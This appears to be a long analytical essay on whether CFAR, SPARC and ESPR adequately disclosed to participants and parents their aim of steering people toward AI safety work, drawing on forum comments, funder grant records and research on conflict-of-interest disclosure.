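A declaration informs people only if they can understand it, and CFAR's first attempt was hard to understand. In the comments on *CFAR's new mission statement (on our website)* (Salamon, 2016), owencb called the text "extremely jargon-heavy" and listed "double crux", "original seeing" and "existential risk" among the obstacles. Another commenter pointed out that "existential risk" and "AI safety" appeared in the second bullet point with no definition, and Salamon agreed to add links. owencb suggested a much plainer version, which said that CFAR wanted to develop a community with high standards of reasoning, "at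 least part of which is devoted to reducing existential risk from AI".

The difficulty went beyond style. Zolayvar (2016), in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, put a claim up for debate. Salamon wrote in a comment on it that CFAR should be about "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", and admitted that she had not yet found a clear way to say what she meant. A parent who read that phrase on an application form would learn very little from it.

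### The publicity test

The publicity test behind Salamon's rule about methods appears in Immanuel Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), which held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with publicity. Kant reasoned that if a plan would fail once announced, because everyone affected would resist it, the plan must threaten them unjustly.

John Rawls applied a similar idea to the basic rules of a society. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), people choosing principles of justice must assume that everyone will know the principles in force. They therefore cannot choose a principle that works only while most people are unaware of it. Sissela Bok, in *Lying* (1978), used publicity to judge individual deceptions by asking whether the liar could defend the lie openly to reasonable people. Liars could not choose an audience that already shared their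 aims.

Suppose the director of a free ten-day camp hopes a few of her 30 students will go into AI safety. Every student takes a daily walk with a mentor. The director uses the applications to pick the five most likely recruits, pairs them with the mentors who talk best about AI, and tells everyone the pairs are random. A student who knew the truth would see the mentor's interest differently and might ask for someone else. The plan fails the test because it depends on students not knowing how they were paired.

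The director could instead write on the application form that the camp hopes to interest some students in AI safety and pairs mentors with students partly for that reason. She could also let any student change mentors. The walks might then be the same, and the mentors could argue for AI safety as hard as they liked. The publicity test permits this, provided students who know the reason for the pairing find the walks just as persuasive.

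The test also allows surprises. A class on overconfidence might begin with a quiz full of trick questions, which would be useless if students had seen them in advance. But the quiz will still work if the camp announces that some exercises contain traps and explains each one afterwards. Salamon's rule is about whether people know "the algorithm" behind a method, which here is the policy of setting traps, not the answers to individual questions.

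Kant condemned plans that publicity would defeat, but Salamon's wording also rules out anything that publicity would make even slightly less effective. Under her rule, if the honest application form puts off two students who would have loved the camp, the director has to accept losing them, even if the director thinks their dislike of the subject is mere prejudice.

Kant also noticed that a plan can pass the test and still be unjust, because a ruler with overwhelming power can announce an unjust plan and carry it out anyway. A camp has a little of this power over teenagers who are far from home. The director could announce that mentors will press the five chosen students every day until they agree to work on AI, and the pressure might still work. Salamon's other rule handles this case better, because few thoughtful people would want to attend such a camp.

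### The donors who thought disclosure was not enough

A lawyer working on homelessness, who had attended one of CFAR's first short camps in 2011, wrote one of the longest objections under Salamon's post. The lawyer thanked Salamon for her openness but wrote that "transparency alone won't be enough", and now expected to stop making modest annual donations.

The lawyer worried mainly about how CFAR would develop its methods. Staff who work almost entirely with people concerned about AI risk, and spend their free time with people who mostly share that concern, will be tempted to look for and teach only the methods of reasoning that support it. This could happen without anyone being dishonest. The lawyer added that people who give AI the highest priority may think in similar ways, so an organisation made up of them would miss techniques that other kinds of people might invent, even if its staff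 "somehow maintain perfect intellectual honesty".

Disclosure does little to solve this problem. A participant who knows an instructor cares about AI can be more sceptical of what the instructor says about AI, but can't account for a useful technique the instructor never discovered or chose not to teach.

The lawyer thought CFAR should run courses for AI researchers, but not specialise in them completely. CFAR could run four seminars a quarter for AI researchers, instead of two for them and two for the general public. The lawyer expected the benefit of the two extra AI seminars to be smaller than the loss from hearing from fewer people with other interests. On this view, complete specialisation would increase the risk from AI, so even someone who cared only about that risk should oppose it.

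The lawyer gave no example of a technique that CFAR had slanted or overlooked, so the concern was a prediction about a mission only days old. Another commenter suggested a thought experiment in which two copies of the same team work separately for two years, one on general rationality and the other on AI safety, and then each writes a curriculum on the other's subject. If the AI safety team wrote an equally good general curriculum, the lawyer's fear would look exaggerated. A single small nonprofit can't run that experiment, but independent teachers could review a real curriculum for missing methods and objections.

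Another donor had already been giving less than they might have, partly because CFAR "seemed to be biased in the causes they pushed for". This donor now refused to give CFAR "even 1 cent" and offered to give more generously to a cause-neutral institute if someone founded one. A third commenter liked the new direction and planned to keep donating. Three people are too few to represent CFAR's donors, but the second donor's comment shows that ambiguity about the mission had been costing CFAR some money before it declared a cause.

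The most developed proposal for separation came from a commenter on the original announcement who agreed that AI safety was important. The commenter wanted a new organisation to work on reasoning about AI while CFAR kept its name and continued with general rationality. The commenter's model was Open Philanthropy, which had split off from the charity evaluator GiveWell without replacing it. The commenter feared that an organisation with an explicit AI mission would put more pressure on people to accept the community's consensus on AI instead of thinking it through. Outsiders might also suspect that its general courses served an underlying agenda, even if it taught them sincerely.

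Salamon replied that there was probably not enough money or staff to run a good general organisation in CFAR's place. She said a colleague would soon launch a small spin-off, Convergence, which would arrange structured conversations between people who disagreed and would take no position on AI. The commenter welcomed this but thought Convergence too specialised to resolve the issue. Another participant said CFAR would probably help anyone who wanted to found a cause-neutral successor, which still left someone else to do the work and raise the money.

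### The reply that a declared aim helps people coordinate

Salamon's supporters argued that the lawyer's comparison of seminars left out a benefit. One of them, commenting on *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*, said that a declared aim could give a group "common knowledge" that all its members were dedicated to AI safety. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on.

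Suppose two CFAR alumni would each leave a job to start an AI safety project, but only if the other did too. If each privately cares about AI but is unsure of the other's commitment, both may stay where they are. A public commitment to the cause makes it easier for each to rely on the other. The supporter argued that when an organisation presents itself as roughly neutral, "these assumptions shatter". They also thought CFAR's willingness to give up its neutrality might persuade some outsiders to take AI safety more seriously.

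Declaring the cause does help, but mainly people who have already chosen it. *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* named three groups that CFAR hoped to serve: people in AI and machine learning who cared about the problem, people in effective altruism looking for careers that do the most good, and "rationality geeks" who wanted to work seriously on how thinking works. The first group loses very little when a course is openly about AI safety. Someone who comes to a mainline workshop to make better decisions about their marriage or their business gains nothing from the others' shared commitment, and may even find it harder to disagree because everyone else seems to have settled the question.

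Another supporter, defending CFAR's record against the lawyer, pointed to Elon Musk's pledge of $10 million for AI safety. The pledge followed a conference run by the Future of Life Institute. The institute's leaders had attended CFAR, and it relied on many volunteers whom CFAR had inspired. If the story is right, CFAR helped AI safety a great deal while calling itself cause-neutral, which supports the lawyer's case at least as much as the supporter's.

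Announcing a cause may also change an organisation's aims. Some effective altruist groups later moved towards recruiting openly for AI safety. *The soul of EA is in trouble* considers the claim that this made them more honest, because career changes into AI had always been, to some degree, their main measure of success, and calls it "question-begging". If the groups had sincerely wanted people to do the most good, all things considered, then part of their aim had been to help people work out for themselves what that was. Similarly, a camp that replaces "we want you to think well" with "we want you to work on AI" might be admitting what it always wanted or giving up something it used to value, and a critic would need to know which before praising the new wording as honest.

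### Experiments on disclosing a conflict of interest

Psychologists have tested whether people are better off when an adviser admits to having an interest in their decision. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked volunteers to guess the value of the coins in jars they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each volunteer received a suggestion from an adviser who had seen the jars more closely. The guessers were paid more for accurate guesses, and so were some advisers. Other advisers were paid more when the guess was high, and only some of the guessers paired with them were told about this conflict of interest.

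| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | about $16 | about $14 |
| High guess, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| High guess, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers whose conflict was disclosed made suggestions about $4 higher than those whose conflict was not. The guessers became more sceptical, but they increased their discount by less than $3, so their guesses ended up higher than when they didn't know about the conflict. They also earned less, while the advisers earned more.

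The researchers gave two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate. Advisers may also feel freer to give biased advice after a warning, since listeners can no longer claim they didn't know about the bias. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same three researchers, found support for both explanations.

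That paper also found that listeners discounted biased advice more adequately when they saw it alongside unbiased advice. This supports Salamon's second commitment, because a student who hears an AI safety researcher and a well-informed sceptic on the same afternoon can compare the researcher's claims with the sceptic's. Telling the student only that the researcher has strong views doesn't show how much to discount those claims.

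Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. In experiments reported in *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted advisers less after learning of a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow their advice. Once the adviser's interest is known, turning down the advice can look like an accusation of bias or a refusal to help. A 17-year-old might feel this pressure when a mentor they admire says over dinner how much they hope the student will work on AI.

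The pressure fell when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, when people could decide in private, and when they could change their minds later. A camp could apply all three findings fairly easily by stating its aim on the application form, asking for no career commitments during the program, and offering further help regardless of which cause a student chooses.

Later results have been more mixed. Ismayilov and Potters titled their 2013 paper *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and found that more of them avoided one when they would have to disclose it. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms*, found that disclosure could reduce bias where advisers worked under a strong norm of putting the client first.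 A review by Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, *Disclosure: Psychology Changes Everything* (2014), concluded that disclosure often changes the behaviour of those who have to disclose more than that of the people they inform, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

The coin experiment is a poor model of a reasoning camp in several ways. CFAR's instructors did not earn a bonus for each recruit, and someone who sincerely believes that AI is dangerous may not want to exaggerate. The volunteers also could not look for another adviser, whereas a family that reads about the aim on an application form can choose another camp. The experiments therefore do not undermine the main argument for early disclosure, but they do give good reason to doubt that an instructor protects anyone from a bias by announcing it on the second evening.

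### How separate the organisations would have to be

Separation also has a weakness, because two organisations can have different names but the same people. The participant who valued CFAR's separation from MIRI was relying on this kind of division. The lawyer's worry about methods would also remain if the teachers moved to a separately named organisation but kept the same colleagues, friends and funders.

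A program's new name can mean very little. Timothy Chu, commenting on the claim that Zolayvar posted, thought an AI focus was worth trying and saw damage to CFAR's brand as the main risk. If the focus proved "toxic", he wrote, the same people could start a program under another name, and "people may not remember or care" who they were. He was thinking about reputation rather than proposing to deceive anyone, but a program that recruited better because applicants had forgotten who ran it would fail the publicity test.

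A truly separate teaching organisation would need directors who could refuse a funder's request to favour one cause, and some money from people with no stake in AI. It would also need a rule against passing on the names of promising students without their permission. Its teachers could still hold strong opinions about AI and give them when asked. A commenter under Salamon's post similarly wrote that it was "clearly a bad idea for staff to pretend they have no viewpoints" but that an organisation should avoid taking official positions it doesn't need.

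## What CFAR told its participants, 2012 to 2026

The evidence about CFAR's aims comes from website text, mission statements, public answers and workshop announcements that staff published at the time, and from what some of them later remembered wanting. The recollections are more revealing, but they were written years afterwards, some of them during arguments. Taking both kinds of evidence together, the answers to the four questions differ by period.

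| Workshops | Did CFAR disclose the AI content? | Did it disclose its own aim? | Did anyone disclose the funders' purpose? | Did the aim affect admission or follow-up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minicamps, 2012 | Unclear; there were one or two AI classes | Partly; the tie to MIRI was public | Unclear | Unclear |
| Mainline, to late 2016 | There was no official AI content | Only a general mission | No sign of it | Yes, by Salamon's account |
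| AI programs, from about 2015 | Yes | Yes, at least for AIRCS | Partly; MIRI was a co-organiser | Yes, openly for AIRCS |
| Mainline, December 2016 to 2020 | There was no official AI content | Yes, in obscure language | No sign of it | Yes, by Salamon's account |
| Relaunch, 2025 and 2026 | None announced | Yes, but after the first workshop | Some names and amounts, not purposes | No, as far as Salamon can tell |

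### The minicamps and the cause-neutral years

CFAR grew out of the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, which had said publicly that it wanted to spin off a group to teach rationality. In 2022 Salamon recalled that CFAR was still legally part of MIRI when it ran its first minicamps in 2012, and that these included "a class or two on AI safety". People who had followed the institute's plans online would not have been surprised, but it is unclear what the organisers told everyone else.

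Staff then "kinda dropped" AI from the official program, in Salamon's words, but it remained a substantial motive for her. She thought her co-founder Julia Galef and some others did not share this motive. She said it influenced her efforts to keep control of the organisation, what she wanted the curriculum to include and choices about whom to admit.

The curriculum is weak evidence of recruiting. Salamon had thought that people needed Bayesian reasoning to follow the argument about AI risk. One reader doubted this, because a short story about postage stamps had convinced him of the danger before he knew any such methods. The admissions choices are more serious, because an applicant who lost a place to someone with better prospects in AI safety could not have guessed the reason. Salamon did not say how often this happened.

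Meanwhile, CFAR's early website described a much broader project. Staff wrote that they were "building a real-life community of tens of thousands" of students, entrepreneurs, researchers and others who wanted to use rationality for themselves and for the world. Supporters often called this "raising the sanity waterline", meaning that the public would learn to think better. One supporter used the phrase in 2015 when announcing a second donation of $100.

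Salamon later said that CFAR had really focused on fairly small groups who might do a lot of good, for example by contributing to AI safety. When readers quoted the old website to her, she agreed that "tens of thousands" counted somewhat against her account. She also called CFAR's public statements "deceptive, in a fairly common but nevertheless bad way". She explained that the staff had conflicting hopes for CFAR and tended not to contradict supporters who expected all of them to come true. According to a comment that appears to be hers, staff writing fundraising posts had asked themselves "what can we say that'll sound good and be true", an approach likely to produce half-truths.

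Salamon was the person best placed to make this damaging admission, although it concerns CFAR's statements to the public and to donors, not any particular workshop advertisement. A former colleague disputed it, saying they had tried hard to be honest when speaking for CFAR. The colleague also doubted that the description fitted most of what others at CFAR, including Salamon, had written. Someone who worked at CFAR from 2017 to 2021 recalled that the staff had tried many times to agree on their aims and had mostly failed.

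### The specialised AI programs

Salamon recalls that CFAR also began running courses specifically about AI around 2015. When Salamon posted the new mission statement in December 2016, a reader asked how two of them had gone, "CFAR for ML Researchers" (machine learning) and the "Workshop on AI Safety Strategy". Anyone signing up for either would have expected to hear about AI.

AIRCS, the series for computer scientists, was openly a way to recruit for MIRI. The former staff member who described it under *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* believed that all or most participants had a technical interview before being invited. During the workshop, staff and participants assessed each other, and participants absorbed some of MIRI's culture.

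The program served as an unusual job interview. About a quarter of it was Circling, a kind of group conversation in which people describe what they are feeling and noticing in the moment. An instructor might spend several days talking with someone about personal difficulties, then decide fairly quickly in a staff meeting not to select them. The former staff member said this could feel callous, but knew of no case in which staff had exploited or mistreated a participant.

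AIRCS participants therefore knew much more about the organisers' aim than people at the mainline workshop. The former staff member did not say whether participants also knew how much the personal conversations might count towards the decision. Most candidates would want to know that before talking about their inner conflicts.

In a public online Q&A around the end of 2019, a CFAR staff member said that about half of the staff's workshop days in the previous year had gone into educating potential AI safety researchers, in programs run jointly with MIRI. Many participants attended several workshops, months apart, "as part of a slow acculturation process". The staff member credited the programs with helping to educate a sizable number of the people MIRI had hired in the previous two years, but disliked calling them "outreach", because their main purpose was to help people think sanely about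 a disorienting subject.

### The mainline workshop after December 2016

In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, Salamon announced that CFAR would try to improve thinking among the "relatively small sets of people tackling existential risk". When a reader asked about the workshops for the general public, CFAR replied that it would keep running them, with "less direct focus" but probably about as much development work. It valued an independent community of people interested in rationality, and it still needed the fees for part of its budget. Someone who paid for a general reasoning workshop in 2017 therefore helped fund an organisation that had made AI safety a main aim.

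Applicants could learn this from CFAR's website if they understood the jargon. They were less likely to learn it from the classes because, as Salamon recalls, the mainline workshop still had no explicit AI content.

By 2019 CFAR was also using the mainline workshop to help prepare people to think about AI. In the public question session, the staff member explained that CFAR was developing unusual mental techniques to help people stay sensible while thinking about "singularity scenarios", futures in which AI transforms the world very quickly. The workshop let staff try the techniques on thoughtful people from varied backgrounds, who would notice if one was useless or disruptive, and kept staff from tailoring the techniques too closely to AI safety work. Most teachers try out new material on their students, but few people paying for help with their own decisions would have guessed that this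 material was meant to help people think about AI.

CFAR's staff knew that outsiders misunderstood them. They joked about renaming CFAR the "Center for Bridging between Common Sense and Singularity Scenarios", but bringing "what we do" and "what people think we do" closer together was a real goal for 2020. CFAR stopped its regular workshops that year.

Salamon gave a much fuller account of the funders' purpose in CFAR's December 2025 appeal for donations. She wrote that a large majority of donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people concerned about AI risk. They gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI, or to a lesser extent for other AI safety work, or because they expected it to help in some other way. She did not break the donations down by year, but the period includes the time when CFAR called itself cause-neutral.

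The appeal also describes how the aim affected follow-up with participants. Salamon wrote that she was scared about AI risk all the time and came to the workshops partly to make progress on it. The participants she found most worth her attention, and most worth inviting back, were mainly those who might do good AI safety work and those who might donate, help run the alumni community or spread its culture. She was much less interested in someone with an unfamiliar craft or an unusual way of doing research, because she was too tired to care. She thought she and other leaders had passed this narrow taste on to the alumni.

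She also admitted that she had sometimes seen withholding information about how CFAR worked as a way to stop people criticising its plans. She had earlier blamed most of CFAR's communication gaps on poor planning. That may still be true of most, but some now seem to have been deliberate.

Many participants were not misled. According to the appeal, a significant part of CFAR's workshop income came from effective altruists, many of whom attended to become better at effective altruism. Some of the staff wanted them there for much the same reason. The bait-and-switch charge better fits the participant from May 2016, who valued CFAR's separation from MIRI, though even that person knew that the two shared staff and an office.

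### Sabien's charge and Salamon's reply

Duncan Sabien, CFAR's former curriculum director and the author of its handbook, warned against the relaunched workshops in 2025. He said that he had "directly observed" staff putting their own, often unstated agendas ahead of participants, and that he would not want anyone he loved to be in the care of some of those staff while vulnerable.

Sabien estimated that over 95 per cent of participants had encountered no such problem. CFAR counts about 1,900 attendances at its longer programs, so up to about 95 people could have been affected. That figure is rough, because Sabien's estimate is only an impression and some people attended more than once, but even a few dozen people would be a lot for a small nonprofit.

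The exchange is hard to follow because Sabien edited his comment after Salamon had replied. She remembered the original as accusing her specifically of failing to disclose conflicts of interest. He denied that and listed what he had added, including the phrase most relevant to disclosure, which said that agendas were often not explicit. He maintained that his central claim had not changed. He also said that the agendas were not only about AI, but he described no incidents, so nobody can check how many were about AI.

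Salamon replied that she had generally told participants about any relevant agenda, and a former colleague said this broadly matched their experience of working with her. Her account may well be accurate, but it covers only the people she was trying to recruit. Suppose she spent most of an evening with a promising machine learning student and very little time with a furniture maker at the next table. She would have told the student what she was hoping for, but she would have had nothing to tell the furniture maker because she had no plans for him. He had paid for the same workshop, yet he got less of her time because of her interest in AI.

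Another comment, also apparently Salamon's, goes further than anything in her reply to Sabien. Its author recalled that she and some colleagues had tried to attract people unusually likely to help the world, and to influence them to do what the staff thought would help. She said they had also drawn people into ways of finding meaning that made them "easier to influence and control". She added that she would not have described it that way at the time, and that she believed the staff had also sincerely tried to improve participants' thinking, often successfully. But a method that makes people easier to control would surely work less well if they knew about it. If the description is right, some of what CFAR did was incompatible with the rule Salamon endorsed in 2016.

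Many former participants and staff have said they were glad they went. Sabien argued that such testimony proves little, because if a practice harms only a few people, most attendees will honestly report that they saw nothing wrong. He pointed out that 18 people had voted on his warning and left it with a score of minus two, which suggested that nearly half agreed with him. He is right that the majority's good experience doesn't refute him, but the close vote doesn't confirm what he said either, since many voters may never have seen the conduct he had in mind.

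### The relaunch

CFAR was less active between 2020 and 2025, but it held four free workshops in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022, which it later called experimental, and a short trial course at Arbor Summer Camp in 2025. In the course description, CFAR told people that the course was a beta test and that they would be helping to develop a new workshop. Participants in the older mainline workshops had also helped to test techniques and would have benefited from a similar notice.

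In her 2025 announcement of the new mainline workshops, Salamon answered most of the questions a customer would ask. She compared a workshop to a convention for rationality hobbyists from many schools of thought, and said the second half was a pilot that staff had not yet perfected. The fees were meant to let CFAR roughly break even. Participants could ask for a refund if they decided, two weeks after returning home, that the workshop had not been worth it.

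She was equally direct about the risks. She advised people with a history of mania or psychosis to stay away, or at least to talk to a psychiatrist first, and warned off anyone who hates being told how to think by people who don't understand them. When a commenter pressed her about psychosis, she said that about 1,800 people had attended CFAR's events of four and a half days or more, and that she knew of two who had a full manic or psychotic episode during or shortly after one. She also knew of a third person who had such an episode after accepting a place but before attending.

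AI came up only in a footnote, where Salamon said she had grown worried about certain ways of getting large numbers of people to think alike, and had seen too much of this in her work at CFAR and in her "recruitment for MIRI". An applicant who read the footnote would learn that the director had once recruited for an AI safety organisation, but not whether she still hoped to. One commenter asked whether the workshops served any values that could not be overridden by concern about AI, but nobody answered in the thread.

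In November, CFAR held the first of these workshops, which was its first mainline workshop since 2022. CFAR (2025) answered the question about AI in a series of posts in late December. Salamon wrote that the new CFAR did not work backwards from the goal of recruiting people to AI safety or persuading them to support better AI policies. She wrote that her own motives "do and don't relate to AI safety" and promised a separate post about them. She said that if CFAR couldn't pay its way under the new approach, she would close it rather than return to the old one. She described these principles as subject to change, but said she would review them every three months and announce any changes.

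People who attended the January 2026 workshop near Austin, Texas, could read all this before they travelled. Those who came in November could not.

Salamon took the mood at the November workshop as a sign that the staff had changed. One instructor had liked the participants for the first time, instead of feeling at war with them. In the most popular session, which lasted three and a half hours, participants took turns directing a partner who helped them with whatever they had chosen to work on. These are the organisers' impressions, and a friendly workshop can still recruit people. But instructors probably would enjoy participants' company more if they had stopped ranking them by their usefulness to a cause.

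CFAR has also become more open about its money. On the fundraising site Manifund, CFAR reported $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $166,000 from a private donor in 2025, but did not say what either hoped to achieve. On the same page, CFAR credits its early workshops with prompting many people to go into AI safety. This is a fair description of the past, but some donors may take it as a reason to expect the same from future workshops. In the December appeal, Salamon discouraged donations from effective altruists looking for a proven way to turn money into lives saved.

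CFAR had expected to run about four mainline workshops in 2026. It fell short of its fundraising target, and Salamon later wrote of one workshop in January and the next in September. Participants have published little about the new program. *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* was written because there was "surprisingly little information online" about what happens at a workshop. For now, most of what outsiders know about the new CFAR's aims comes from Salamon.

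## What SPARC and ESPR told applicants and what they told funders

SPARC and ESPR write a home page, an FAQ and an application form for teenagers and their parents, and proposals for funders. Some funders publish their reasons for funding the camps. Many of those reasons are online, so the camps did not keep them secret, but a family would have to know which foundation to look up.

The gap between what applicants and funders were told is widest at SPARC. In 2015 Jacob Steinhardt, one of its organisers, obtained $88,050 from the Future of Life Institute. According to the institute's *Summer Program in Applied Rationality and Cognition* (2023), the organisers proposed a camp that would emphasise AI, correcting cognitive biases and choosing a career that does a lot of good, "including AI safety research as a primary consideration". Many of the classes would cover AI and related technical subjects,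 and two would deal specifically with AI's effects on society.

SPARC's home page for the 2024 camp, *Quantitative rigor meets personal growth*, gave applicants a different description. It offered talented high-school students a free program in which to "develop quantitative skills and apply them to the world", and did not mention AI or any funder. SPARC kept the same text for 2026. The difference may reflect a change in SPARC's aims over the intervening nine years.

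| Date | Camp | Document | Hope or subject matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | SPARC | Proposal to a funder ($88,050) | AI safety research as "a primary consideration" in choosing a career |
| May 2016 | SPARC | Funder's reasons ($304,000) | Awareness of effective altruism and of AI risk |
| May 2017 | ESPR | Funder's reasons ($340,000) | Students oriented to high-impact problems |
| 2018 | SPARC | Funder's reasons ($560,000) | Awareness of effective altruism; no mention of AI |
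| About 2019 | ESPR | Funder's reasons ($510,000) | A larger community working on global catastrophic risks |
| 2021 | ESPR | Website for applicants | AI safety as one of six topics |
| August 2022 | SPARC | Funder's reasons ($700,000) | Projects in effective altruism and catastrophic risk reduction |
| 2024 | SPARC | Home page for applicants | Quantitative skills and clear thinking; no mention of AI |
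| August 2024 | SPARC | Funder's reasons ($180,000) | Operating costs only |
| December 2025 | ESPR | Notice to applicants | AI safety still among the topics |
| Early 2026 | ESPR | Home page for applicants | "AI evaluation" in place of AI safety |
| 2026 | SPARC | Home page for applicants | Same text as in 2024 |
| 2026 | SPARC | Appeal to donors | AI classes that are "more safety oriented" |

### SPARC's proposal and the classes that followed

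The 2015 proposal is the best evidence of what SPARC's organisers wanted, because they wrote it themselves. Most of the other statements of purpose come from a funder, which may have hoped for things the organisers did not care about.

"A primary consideration" could mean that the organisers wanted students to choose AI safety, or only that they wanted students to weigh it seriously against other careers. Grant applicants also tend to stress whatever the funder likes, and the Future of Life Institute was funding AI safety. But neither point explains why families should hear less than the institute did. The organisers could have told parents that AI safety careers would feature prominently, in the same words they used with the funder.

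SPARC's founders were interested in students' careers before this grant. In *SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop*, Critch gave three teaching objectives he expected to carry over from the first camp. Students would learn mathematical tools for "world-scale decisions", such as judging a public policy or the efficiency of a charity. They would practise noticing biases, for instance in choosing a career. They would work on productivity and social skills so that they could join teams "that will work on important problems". He included basic machine learning among the mathematical tools but did not mention AI risk.

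Critch was writing for people who might help with the camp's curriculum or suggest ways to fund it, so he had little reason to hide an interest in AI safety. His list does not rule out that some founders had that interest. Davey describes all five founders as "AI researchers and safety advocates" who wanted to fill several gaps in the education of mathematically strong teenagers, including one in what they learned about AI.

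The camps of 2016 and 2017 roughly matched the proposal. Davey names six of the more than ten classes on AI and related subjects:

- Steinhardt taught "Machine Learning" and "Tensorflow", the latter named after a software library for building machine learning models.
- Paul Christiano taught "Irresponsible Futurism" and "Effective Do-Gooding".
- John Schulman taught "Optimization".
- Michael Webb taught "Long-Term Thinking on AI and Automization".

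At least three of these look like technical classes a university might offer the same students. Webb's class, and perhaps "Irresponsible Futurism", may be the kind of class on AI and society that the organisers had promised. The total of more than ten therefore overstates how much time students spent on AI risk.

AI also took up a fairly small part of the timetable. SPARC's current sample schedule, in *Student life*, has three seminars each morning, followed by electives. At that rate, two two-week camps would have room for sixty or more morning seminars. If the earlier camps had a similar schedule, students spent most of their class time on other subjects, which fits Zhang's statement that the instructors did not push anyone.

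### What Open Philanthropy hoped SPARC would do

In May 2016, Open Philanthropy gave SPARC $304,000 over two years. It was "especially interested" in the possibility that students would become more aware of effective altruism and the issues effective altruists care about, including risks from advanced AI. Its staff reasoned that SPARC attracted unusually talented students and several instructors were strongly interested in effective altruism. Helping the camp grow could therefore increase interest in effective altruism, and so "in causes we are likely to support", among some of the best young mathematicians in the United States.

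These hopes were Open Philanthropy's, and it did not report that SPARC had promised to fulfil them. Some of its reasons had nothing to do with the students. It wanted to pay half the cost of a logistics manager so that Steinhardt, Christiano and others could spend more time on their other work. However, SPARC's staff reviewed the text before Open Philanthropy published it. That does not mean they endorsed it, but from 2016 onwards they knew what their largest funder hoped for and could have told families in a sentence.

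SPARC's whole budget in 2015 was about $90,000. For 2016 it expected $137,000 from Open Philanthropy and about $30,000 from the Future of Life Institute, which together came to nearly twice the 2015 budget. Both funders had connected the camp with AI risk. Some of Open Philanthropy's grant was for alumni events, which it believed could increase the camp's effect on participants. A family choosing a two-week summer program would probably not expect a foundation to pay for contact with their child afterwards.

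Open Philanthropy's later statements were shorter. In 2018 it renewed its support with $560,000 over two years and repeated its interest in effective altruism, but no longer mentioned AI. It referred readers to the 2016 account for its reasons, so the omission is not good evidence that it had lost interest in AI.

By 2022 Open Philanthropy hoped for more than awareness. It thought the camp might lead students to take up projects and ideas connected with effective altruism or with reducing global catastrophic risks. Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)* (2022) describes the same grant but replaces catastrophic risks with "longtermism", the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. A parent who found both versions might wonder which was right, though they overlap because many longtermists work on catastrophic risks.

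Open Philanthropy made the last grant, $180,000 for operational support, in August 2024, and did not state any hope for the students. The money would run the camp for at least a year at the costs its organisers now report. The four grants total about $1.74 million.

### What SPARC leaves off its website

How much applicants in 2016 knew about the AI classes depends on that year's application pages. The comparison is easier for recent camps, and none of the examples they give applicants is about AI. The home page for 2024 and 2026 advertises classes "from causal modeling to cognitive science" and talks by academics, chief executives and philanthropists. SPARC's sample classes cover noticing one's surroundings, cognitive biases, forecasting and spotting bad statistics. Students can also try improvised comedy, estimation contests and a negotiation workshop.

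The organisers gave donors a much fuller description of the 2026 camp. On Manifund they wrote that the staff teaching AI safety had worked at MATS and BlueDot, which train people for AI safety work. Guest speakers had come from the AI company Anthropic, among others. The organisers described their students as interested in subjects such as mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network produces its outputs.

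SPARC therefore tells donors about AI safety classes that it does not mention among the sample classes for applicants. This means it leaves out part of what it teaches, as well as part of why it teaches. The omission may be an oversight by a small staff, since the home page had not changed for two years. Accepted students may also hear more before they travel. But adding one AI safety class to the examples would be easy, and a parent could then ask about it.

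The same appeal shows SPARC's close ties to the finance industry. Its organisers report $120,000 from quantitative trading firms, which would cover most or all of a year's running costs. A former Jane Street trader teaches the class on markets, the staff include an employee of Hudson River Trading, and a speaker has come from Citadel. The organisers do not name the sponsors, so it is unclear whether any of these firms is among them.

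The organisers plan to spend the money from this appeal on students' own projects during and after the camp, not on career changes. They cite earlier projects such as mathematics competitions at alumni's colleges, retreats for programmers and writers, and help with applications to American universities. Such broad support is some evidence against the suspicion that SPARC stays in touch only with students who take up a favoured cause.

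### ESPR's list of topics

ESPR was more open than SPARC about AI safety. On its website, ESPR (2021) listed game theory, cryptography, mathematical logic, AI safety, communication styles and cognitive science, and advertised Shahar Avin, an existential risk researcher, as a past speaker. The team used almost the same list in *Rationality camps in Oxford for 16-20 yo, apply by June 12th*, a call for applicants on the forum LessWrong. Readers of either notice could expect to hear about dangers from AI.

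ESPR's wording has recently become vaguer. *European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) 2026* (2025), a notice that a class blog reposted in December 2025, still included AI safety. *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026* listed only "AI". By early 2026 ESPR had changed its home page to "AI evaluation, argumentation, and cognitive science". The organisers may have changed the classes, or may just have wanted a fresher description, but a parent learns less from "AI" than from "AI safety", because "AI" could equally mean a programming class. *European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR)*, a listing by Homerton College, Cambridge, also included only "AI".

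Given this list, Davey's 2018 description of ESPR as "explicitly focused on AI risk" seems exaggerated. AI safety was one of six topics in 2021, and Shen recalled talks and classes in 2017 on machine learning, cognitive psychology, effective altruism, cryptocurrencies and salsa dancing, though he warned that most of these might not be typical. He later conceded that the camp had not been entirely free of an agenda, since two guest speakers had talked about effective altruism and existential risk. If Davey was right, though, ESPR was open about its focus on AI risk, which would count in its favour.

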